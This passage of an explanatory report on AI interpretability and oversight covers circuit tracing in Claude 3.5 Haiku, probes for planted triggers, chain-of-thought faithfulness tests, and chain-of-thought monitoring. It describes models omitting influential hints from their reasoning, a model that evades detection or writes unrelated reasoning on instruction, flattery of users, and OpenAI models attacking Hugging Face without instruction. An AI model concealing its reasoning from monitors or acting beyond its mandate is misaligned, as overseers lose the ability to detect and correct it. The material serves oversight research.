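Surrogates, LIME and SHAP describe what a model computes, either for all inputs or for those close to a particular input. They can also help explain why it computes that, if someone who knows the field looks at the result. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that seemed to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned the weather in the photographs. A heatmap showing which parts of the picture mattered most would probably have highlighted clouds. An officer would not have needed to know how the network detects clouds to see that they were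 a bad reason to shoot.

Marr's levels also show how symbols can explain a non-symbolic model. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that a symbolic system can correctly describe the problem people solve, even if the mechanism that solves it is closer to a neural network. Similarly, "the sum modulo 113" is a symbolic description of the problem the adding network solves, although nobody wrote a rule for addition into the network.

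The boundaries between the levels aren't always clear. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. McCracken and colleagues place their unified account of modular addition at the computational level, but it describes how a network narrows down the answer, which sounds more like an algorithm. Some of the disagreement about clock and pizza may therefore be about how finely to distinguish one procedure from another.

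### Which explanation each oversight task needs

To set limits on a system's use, overseers mainly need a global explanation of where its outputs are reliable. That explanation has to cover the outputs the deployer uses and the customers it assesses. The surrogate that matches every verdict above €23,000 is good enough for accepting or refusing those applicants, but not for setting interest rates. When a model has too many possible inputs to try, a provider who knows the intermediate steps can use them to choose which inputs to test. For example, someone who knows the pizza procedure would test nearly opposite numbers first.

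Contesting a single decision requires a local explanation, but attributions such as SHAP values can mislead. For the applicant with a missed payment, low income and high debt, the missed payment has by far the largest value. If it turns out to be a clerical error, correcting it won't change the decision, because low income and high debt are still enough for a refusal. It would be more useful to tell the applicant what would have to change for the bank to accept them. Attributions are more useful to an employee who suspects a data error because, as Zednik notes, a mistake in an influential input is more likely to cause a wrong output than a misspelled surname.

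Explanations of individual steps matter most for diagnosing a fault. The dashboard employee can notice the odd scores of richer customers without such an explanation, but an engineer who wants to repair the network directly has to trace those scores to the weight of 0.3. Alternatively, the provider could retrain the network on more data about richer customers and test the new scores without finding out which unit was responsible.

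## How far can the steps inside a language model be traced?

An engineer could trace the loan network's odd scores to a weight of 0.3 because the network has only nine parameters. A language model has billions, and most of its hidden units are hard to interpret on their own. Researchers have therefore looked for parts that are easier to interpret, and for ways to trace how those parts produce a particular word. One of the most detailed attempts comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

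### Why single units are hard to read

A neuron, or hidden unit, in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

Suppose a model has two neurons for three concepts. "Cat" turns on the first neuron, "mortgage" turns on the second, and "Tuesday" turns on both. Someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it responds to cats and Tuesdays, but couldn't tell from it which of the two was present. The pattern across both neurons is more informative, because (1, 0) means a cat and (1, 1) means a Tuesday. A text about a cat and a mortgage would also produce (1, 1), so the arrangement works only if such texts are rare.

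Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern of activity that stands for something identifiable. They can't look up a model's features, because training never labelled them, and there may be millions.

### Learning a dictionary of features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained dictionaries of features for two Anthropic models, a small research model with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. Each feature in the dictionary reads the activations at one layer and computes a weighted sum. If the sum is below a threshold, the feature stays at zero. Otherwise, it adds its own pattern to a reconstruction of what the neurons in that layer and later layers put out. Training adjusts the features to minimise

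$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{penalty for active features}),$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the real output of the neurons in layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features, and usually a worse reconstruction.

The penalty makes the features readable. In the two-neuron example, the dictionary could describe (1, 1) exactly as "Tuesday" or as "cat" plus "mortgage". The penalty favours "Tuesday" because that description uses only one feature. It is nearly always right, though it would be wrong for the rare text about a cat and a mortgage.

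After training, the researchers look at the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a label. They sometimes started from labels that software had suggested, but generally found human labels more reliable. The largest dictionaries had these properties:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
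| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

### From a dictionary to a graph

The researchers next build a replacement model, which keeps the original model's attention but replaces its neurons with the features. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so including easier tokens would probably raise the figure. Still, a 50% match is too low for the replacement to be a good stand-in for the original.

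Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a separate version for each prompt. At every layer, they add an error term for what the reconstruction missed, and they copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. The output matches the original model's exactly only because of these corrections, so the match doesn't show that the features work the way the original model does.

Copying the attention patterns also makes the input to each feature a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. The loan network works the same way once its inputs are fixed. For the refused applicant, the first hidden unit contributed 2.55 to $z$, the second contributed −0.99, and the constant added −0.6. Drawing an arrow for each contribution, including those from income and debt to the hidden units, would produce an attribution graph. Each arrow's value is the activation at its start multiplied by a weight.

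The graph for a language model also shows the error terms. Suppose an engineer could account for only 1.4 of the first hidden unit's activation of 1.7. The other 0.3 would appear in the graph with arrows going out of it and none coming in. It would affect the answer, but the graph wouldn't show where it came from.

A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They can typically remove 90% of the features and other nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features the graph still shows. In the graph for one prompt about an acronym, this score was 0.87 out of 1 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. The researchers then group similar features by hand, since no automatic method they tried was good enough, and usually publish a diagram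 with a handful of boxes.

### Testing a graph by changing the model

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested such hypotheses by changing features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

In the researchers' introductory example, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers Austin. The graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also shows a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because otherwise the swap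 wouldn't have led it to name California's capital.

Predictions are less reliable across the whole graph. Ameisen and colleagues compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of switching the first one off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in the replacement model and the original model, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The tests in the case studies are also fairly lenient, because the researchers usually change several features at once, choose the layer where the effect is largest, and check only the direction of the result.

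### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The two papers trace how the model completes "36+59=". It turns out to work on the problem in several ways at once, which come down to two main routes:

- **The rough size.** Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This activates a feature for a sum near 92.
- **The last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for adding 6 and 9. This activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

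Neither the estimate of 92 nor the last digit, 5, is enough alone. Together they are, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart and a slightly wrong estimate still identifies the right one. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the model's answer.

This method partly resembles that of the networks that add on a clock, since the last digit is the remainder after division by 10. Ameisen and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with other research that found a clock method in language models. But some of their features, such as one for results that begin with 95, don't fit a description in terms of circles.

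The researchers tested the two routes by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the model handles the last digit and the rough size largely separately, but it was not precise enough to predict every wrong answer.

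Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method children learn at school, saying it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features. The reply is partly right, because the model does use a memorised result for 6 + 9, but in the trace it gets the tens from a rough estimate instead of carrying. According to the researchers, a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do addition separately. An overseer who relied on the reply would have the correct sum but a wrong account of the steps, a problem that also affects longer written reasoning.

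Tracing also showed where else the model uses these steps. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references. In one reference, the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, and adding 36 gives a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone who tested the model only on sums would have no reason to connect the two tasks.

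Addition was an unusually easy case, because the researchers could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Before that check, they had labelled features from ordinary text and made many mistakes. For example, they mistook the feature for adding 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 often came next. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so similar mistakes in labelling features for those requests would be much harder to find.

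### How much tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They admit that this is difficult to measure, and the published examples come from the successful quarter. Even for those prompts, the graphs explain only a small part of what the model does.

Tracing is also slow. A trained person can spot an important mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes, but usually needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture, before any follow-up tests. Anthropic has elsewhere estimated a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains one token, so tracing a 200-token answer at one or two hours per token would take 200 to 400 hours, or five to ten weeks of full-time work. An overseer wouldn't trace every "the" and "of" in practice, but still couldn't trace even a few answers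 a day.

Tracing also takes computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that building a dictionary for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and that a larger dictionary for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. A provider does this only once per model, so it matters much less than the labour if people want many graphs.

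The failures they describe have several causes:

- **Attention.** Given a story about Aunt Sally that breaks off at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the story, but not why the model looked there. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, it similarly misses how the model knew that 1945 was correct.
- **Error terms.** The model refused a request for malware that the user had disguised with odd spelling and capitals. Almost everything in the graph at the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.
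- **Features that are off.** Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default and which familiar names switch off. To explain why the model invented an answer, researchers need to know why these features were off, but the graphs normally show only active ones.
- **Features that are too specific.** The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during". No single feature was active for all twelve.

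Other methods can fill some of these gaps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers explained cases like Aunt Sally in very small transformers. One part of the attention mechanism passes information about each word to the word after it. Another part can then find the word that came after "Aunt" earlier in the text and copy it. But in larger models the mechanism is more complicated, and researchers have to suspect it exists before they can look for it.

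The same survey reports that a circuit, whose parts can be features as well as neurons, usually explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for. It also reports that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. The 60–80% figure isn't directly comparable with the figure of a quarter, because it measures how much a circuit explains once researchers have one, while Lindsey and colleagues were estimating how often they learned anything satisfying at all.

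Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about using such methods to audit models for deception or hidden goals, but don't think the current version is ready. They say it would very likely miss computation that matters for safety. An audit that found nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Training a model to be easier to trace

A developer can try to train a model whose steps are easier to trace, instead of trying to interpret a finished one. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept.

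According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, fewer than 1% of the weights remain in the sparsest of these models, so each neuron receives input from far fewer others and the circuits for particular tasks are much smaller. The researchers tested these circuits by replacing the activations of selected parts of the model with their average values. The model could still do a task when only the circuit for that task was left intact, but could not do it properly without the circuit.

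Making a model sparser usually makes it easier to explain but worse at its tasks. Making it larger improves this trade-off, so a large sparse model can perform as well as a smaller one while having simpler circuits. But sparse models take substantially more computing power than usual to train, and their circuits are hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, a small fraction of GPT-2's size. An explanation of a sparse model also applies only to that model, so a bank would have to use the sparse model itself to benefit.

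A less drastic option is to make only the attention sparse. The survey reports that Florent Draye and colleagues adapted a trained language model so that each part of its attention draws on only a few tokens, with performance close to the original's. Attribution graphs for the adapted model had fewer components, which makes them easier to read and probably helps with the gap around attention. Someone still has to work out why the model attends to those tokens.

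An older attempt shows how such constraints can fail. In 2022, researchers changed the neurons so that a strongly active one would suppress the others, and more neurons came to stand for a single concept. But the constraint also moved a mixture of other concepts into the weakly active neurons, where people were less likely to look, and a later step in the network amplified these signals.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

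An overseer may not need to follow every step if the important ones pass through a part of the model that people can read. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have something like this. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that only a small part of what the brain processes becomes available for reasoning and speech.

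Their tool is called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens finds which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize" by averaging an activation's effect on later output across many contexts. These concepts make up what the researchers call the J-space, and they need not appear in the text.

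In Anthropic's example, once the concept of France is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. In the experiments, patterns in the J-space affected how well the model did such tasks, even though they were smaller than other activity in the network. When the researchers stopped the model from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

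This could save an overseer a lot of work, because a list of concepts is much shorter than an attribution graph. But the list doesn't show how the concepts combine to produce an answer. The lens also leaves out a lot, since the same experiments show that the model can speak fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar without the J-space. If a model had learned to associate a foreign place of birth with bad debts, that association might work more like a simple fact than like deliberate reasoning, and might never appear in the J-space.

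In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work as neuroscientists and describe the J-space as being in a band of intermediate layers. They discussed the research with Jack Lindsey before publication, and the Anthropic team changed its report partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore more like a peer review than an independent replication.

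### Different aims for interpretability

Laboratories disagree about how much of a model researchers should try to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes an "ambitious" approach, aimed at a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from a "pragmatic" one, aimed at methods that help with particular safety tasks. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from the ambitious approach towards the pragmatic one.

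Good evidence supports a pragmatic approach. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise a concept in a model's activations. The survey reports that probes have detected concepts better than dictionaries of features have. Researchers have also used them to detect hidden triggers planted in a model. Probes take little compute to run. An overseer can use one to detect that a concept is present, but not to learn what the model does with it.

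A probe also finds only what somebody has thought to look for, which is a large part of Lindsey and colleagues' argument for the more ambitious approach. When they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. They had expected it to improvise until it reached the last word, and nobody would have trained a probe for planned rhymes without suspecting that they existed. When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the dictionary lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan.

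Tracing can suggest what might go wrong, and probes can then monitor for it. When the University of Oxford announced the survey in November 2026, it said that the researchers don't regard understanding how models work as a solution to AI safety on its own. They propose judging an explanation by how accurately it identifies the process behind a behaviour, how much it covers, whether it stays the same when the analysis is repeated, whether experiments confirm it, and whether people can understand it. A graph with 27 nodes might be easy to understand but cover too little.

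### Will the gaps close?

Optimists can point to steady technical progress. In the work of Ameisen and colleagues, larger dictionaries reproduced the model's activations better, and automatic tests rated their features as easier to interpret. Features that write to many layers also did much better than features that write to one. On one prompt, a strict measure of how much of the graph consists of complete explanations rose from 0.37 with single-layer features to 0.61 with many-layer features. Sparse training and the Jacobian lens, which came later, address different parts of the problem. Lindsey and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how useful such methods can be, and they expect AI to help with the work.

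More people can now trace a model's steps. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that produces attribution graphs for openly available models, and says that these graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model takes. A later paper on the software, *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. These models are much larger than the networks that do clock arithmetic, but Llama 3.1 405B is almost 30 times larger still. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic has studied with attribution graphs, is now two years old.

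The same experiments are part of the reason to think that some of a model's computation will remain unexplained. As the dictionaries grew, adding features helped less and the features became more specific, so a model can end up with many features for "during" and none that covers every case. Larger dictionaries were also slightly worse at predicting the effects of changes several layers later. A dictionary can therefore get better at reproducing the neurons' output while getting worse at predicting how the model would respond to a change, which an engineer needs to know to repair the model.

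Lindsey and colleagues call the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers their most consistent finding. They suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. Better tools might not help, because a complete graph of that size would have the same problem as the complete record of the 6502 chip. The worst-case proofs about finding circuits don't settle the question.

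Coverage will probably keep growing, but some of the computation will probably remain unexplained. This would matter little for oversight if the unexplained part were only grammar and other routine work, but the disguised malware request is a reason to doubt that. Ameisen and colleagues think the error terms dominated there because the prompt was so unlike the dictionary's training text. Overseers most need an explanation when a system meets something unusual, and a coverage figure from ordinary text may be a poor guide to those cases.

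## Does a model's written reasoning show its intermediate steps?

Tracing every token of a 200-token answer could take five to ten weeks. But reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and an overseer can read it in a few minutes without knowing anything about neural networks. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares this text to what a tutor might say while helping a student.

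Suppose the bank gives a language model the file on the applicant who earns €30,000 and owes €20,000. The file includes a note from the branch manager, who would rather not lend. The model writes these lines and then refuses the loan:

1. The applicant earns €30,000 a year and owes €20,000.
2. The debt is about 67% of yearly income.
3. The bank's guideline allows at most 50%.
4. The applicant started their current job only five months ago.
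5. The risk is too high, so the bank should refuse.

This text might omit something that influenced the answer, such as the manager's note, even though it looks like a step explanation that a bank employee could use. It might also include steps that didn't influence the answer. For example, if the model would have refused the applicant even after twenty years in the same job, line 4 made no difference.

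### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for omissions in a model's written reasoning by adding something that influences its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

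A model may switch to the hinted answer for reasons other than the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same questions twice without a hint. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. Anthropic's later work corrected for random guessing, but METR points out that a model may rule out some options and guess among the rest. Even so, Claude probably didn't disclose most of the hints it used. If three in ten of its apparent uses of a hint were lucky guesses, the disclosure rate would rise from 25% to only about 36%.

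The rates also depend heavily on the setup. In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed 60% of the hints that cited someone's opinion and none of those that looked like grading code. METR found that small changes in how a hint appeared could shift such results. In another study that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. So an overseer has no single disclosure rate to apply to a new model or a new kind of influence.

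How much an overseer can detect also depends on whether they see the model's reasoning or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 openly available reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither. An overseer who read only the answers would therefore miss about two thirds of these influences, while one who also read the reasoning would miss about one in eight. These models disclosed hints in their reasoning much more often than Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did, but the studies used different models, so the gap is weak evidence about whether disclosure has improved.

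### Steps that played no part

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an explanation unless its steps are sound, affect the answer, and include everything relevant that affected it. They give several examples of text that doesn't meet these conditions.

In one example, a model is asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It wrongly writes that the third side is 16 cm, but then uses the correct length, 13 cm, in the sum and gets the right perimeter of 30 cm. Following the written steps would have given 33 cm, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text.

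In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which is the hinted answer divided by 5. The researchers analyzed the model's internals and found that the answer came from the hint and that the written steps had little effect on it.

Barez and colleagues think the design of transformers partly explains such failures. A transformer computes many things in parallel, but its text has to present them one after another. One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, which described carrying the 1. They also cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, improved a model's performance on certain tasks. Some of the benefit of a chain of thought may therefore come from the extra computation, regardless of what the words mean.

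These failures don't seem to be the norm in reasoning models. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for plainly illogical shortcuts in written solutions to maths problems. Human reviewers confirmed such shortcuts on 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its ordinary mode, 5 of 114 when it reasoned at length first, and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete text with an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of what happens in a transformer. In some models, other measures of faithfulness passed more than half of the texts that had failed a hint test. This is a good defence of the steps that the text does contain, but it doesn't help an overseer who is worried about the manager's note, because in that case the omitted steps are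 the ones that matter.

### Text that matters and text that is complete

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two questions as one, whether the text affects the answer and whether it covers everything that does. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer. The loan trace could be causal but incomplete if both the debt ratio and the manager's note contributed to the refusal. A trace could also list all the real reasons without being causal, if the refusal was in effect determined before the model wrote anything. Deleting the list would then not change the answer.

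Testing whether a step matters is fairly simple in principle. The bank could change "67%" in line 2 to "37%", let the model continue from there, and see whether it still refuses. But if the debt ratio and the short time in the job are each enough for a refusal, changing only one of them has no visible effect, as with the three-question loan scorer. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a step is irrelevant if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. They also note that edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's response to it may not be representative.

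Completeness is much harder to test. The bank can check for the influence of the manager's note because it knows about the note, but it can't list every other possible influence.

### When a model has to write

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's written reasoning can be very useful for safety even when it is incomplete. The group, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposes that an automated monitor read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious. The monitor only needs the text to contain signs of misbehaviour when misbehaviour occurs, not a full account of the computation.

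They give two reasons to expect such signs. The first is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though training could change this habit. The second is that on hard enough tasks, they have to. Suppose a transformer has 60 layers, and a task takes 200 operations that each need the result of the one before. Even if every layer performed one of these operations, the model could complete only 60 before it had to produce a token. Later layers can pass results back to earlier ones only through the text, which the model reads again from the first layer, so the model has to write down something that carries its progress forward.

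People may not be able to understand the reasoning a model writes out. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be understandable by default, because models learn from human language, but they warn that further training could make it less so. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good is especially risky, since the model may learn to produce good-looking text without behaving any better. They also accept that a model could write down harmless parts of its reasoning and leave out the rest.

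METR tested the argument by making the hints harder. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in the text. METR wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One, made to look like a programmer's note, gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002, so the model had to count 54 characters to reach 4,056. The model had failed each maths problem in all ten attempts without a hint, so a correct answer very likely came from the hint.

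In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard to use without writing, METR found only three where the text plausibly neither showed the main steps from the clue to the answer nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in Anthropic's tests. With the clue "7 + 8 × 2", for example, a text would pass if it worked out the sum but claimed the numbers came from a dream. When METR required the text to mention the clue, the three models it tested were unreliable even with hard clues.

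METR also asked another model, OpenAI's o3, to judge from the question, the reasoning and the answer whether a run had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. Surprisingly, it detected clue use about 99% of the time even when the clue was easy.

These results probably don't carry over to the loan decision. The maths problems were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a proper derivation looked odd. A refusal doesn't stand out in the same way, because a model can easily write a sensible case for one, whatever the actual cause. METR accepts that simple behaviour, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, may leave no trace in the text. A bank would worry about the same kind of influence on its loan decisions.

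False alarms would also create extra work. If an undisclosed influence affected 10 of 10,000 decisions, a monitor as accurate as METR's would probably catch all ten but also flag about 380 others. An employee would have to examine about 390 decisions, rather than all 10,000, to find the ten.

### Measuring how much a monitor can learn

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. This definition concerns how useful the text is rather than whether it is a faithful account. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats legibility and coverage as separate parts of monitorability. The five lines about the loan are legible, but their coverage is poor if the manager's note mattered.

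OpenAI's 13 evaluations include planted hints, maths problems with only a few possible solution methods, and coding tasks where researchers can check independently whether the model cheated. A monitor must both catch real cases and clear innocent ones to score well, so one that flagged everything would score zero. OpenAI found that monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Two large training runs didn't noticeably reduce monitorability. However, monitorability was very low on a task about whether a model tells users what they want to hear, which closely resembles the case of the manager's note.

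In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported lower monitorability than for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this is mostly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrows when the two models' texts are equally long, but it remains in some cases. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Astra's final answers in this test mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so an overseer would have done well to read both the chain of thought and the final answers.

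Astra can also control its written reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented poor control as reassuring, since a model that can't shape its reasoning probably can't disguise it. When OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it all in lowercase, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length texts. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in only 16.1% of them, and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. OpenAI once asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk and then answered correctly. Recalling a name doesn't require any writing, so the text could be about anything.

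Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning that a task requires, as we would expect from Korbak and colleagues' argument. Although OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall, the chain of thought is now a weaker check on its behaviour.

### Reasoning without text

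The argument that models have to write out their intermediate steps assumes that they can do only a limited amount of computation between tokens. Some newer designs raise this limit. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, reports that part of Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces any text. If a 60-layer model ran 20 of its layers four times, it could perform up to 120 operations in a row per token instead of 60. The model could then do more tasks without writing out the intermediate steps, which would exist only as numbers inside the network.

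Looped transformers are attractive mainly because they need less computing power. Kahn cites studies in which they matched ordinary transformers with 50% to 90% less. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to the critics that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. He also co-wrote Korbak's paper, which had named such designs as a threat to monitoring.

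It isn't clear how much the loops contributed to Astra's lower monitorability. One would expect shorter texts if more of the reasoning happened inside the network, but OpenAI had already suggested that making models larger could have the same effect. Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might loop far more of their models.

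Losing the text could make incidents harder to investigate. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. The chains of thought didn't have to be complete to be useful for this.

### What the loan trace supports

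The bank employee can check the five lines as an argument for refusing the loan. The income and debt match the file, €20,000 is 67% of €30,000, and the employee can look up the 50% figure in the guideline. If every line is right, the bank has a reason to refuse, however the model reached its answer. If a line is wrong, the employee should look into it, but the decision could still be correct, as with the triangle.

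The employee can't tell from reading the reasoning whether the debt ratio affected the decision. To find out, the bank has to edit that line and run the model again. If the model now usually accepts the applicant, the ratio mattered. If it still refuses, the result is inconclusive, because the applicant's short time in the job may be enough on its own to cause a refusal.

The trace also does not show that the manager's note had no effect. The bank can test for an effect by running the file many times with the note and many times without it. If the model refuses 90 times out of 100 with the note and 60 out of 100 without it, the note influences the decision, even if no trace mentions it.

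The absence of the note from the trace is more reassuring if such an influence would usually show up in the text. Suppose the employee starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the note swayed the model. If models disclose influences like this 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, a trace that doesn't mention the note lowers the chance only to about 16%. If the text were as revealing as it was in METR's experiment, a clean result from the monitor would lower it to about 0.2%. The 16% figure is the better guide here, because a model can easily compare one ratio with a limit without writing anything down.

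A suspicious trace deserves more weight than an innocent one. If the model had written in line 4 that the manager wanted a refusal and that it should find grounds for one, the employee should delay the decision and investigate, even though that sentence might also have played no part in the model's answer. An innocent trace is better evidence when the task needs long planning, such as an agent's work across hundreds of files, as long as the model still has to write down its plan and people can read it.

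## Do explanations make people better overseers?

An employee who checks the loan trace line by line might catch a mistake in it. But an explanation can also make people less careful, because reasons make a wrong answer look better supported. Researchers have tested which effect is stronger by giving explanations to only some people and measuring how often each group follows bad advice.

### Showing people the formula

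*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, mostly with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone with a model saw essentially the same predictions for the same apartments, but only some of them also saw its formula. The simpler version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and the longer one used eight features.

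In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given an eight-feature black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments were chosen so that the formula would misprice them. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula counted $1,050,000 for bathrooms alone and predicted far too high a price. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake *less* than people who couldn't. Judging from the test statistics, the gap was small, about 0.2 standard deviations. It was about 0.35 when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and prices typical of the United States.

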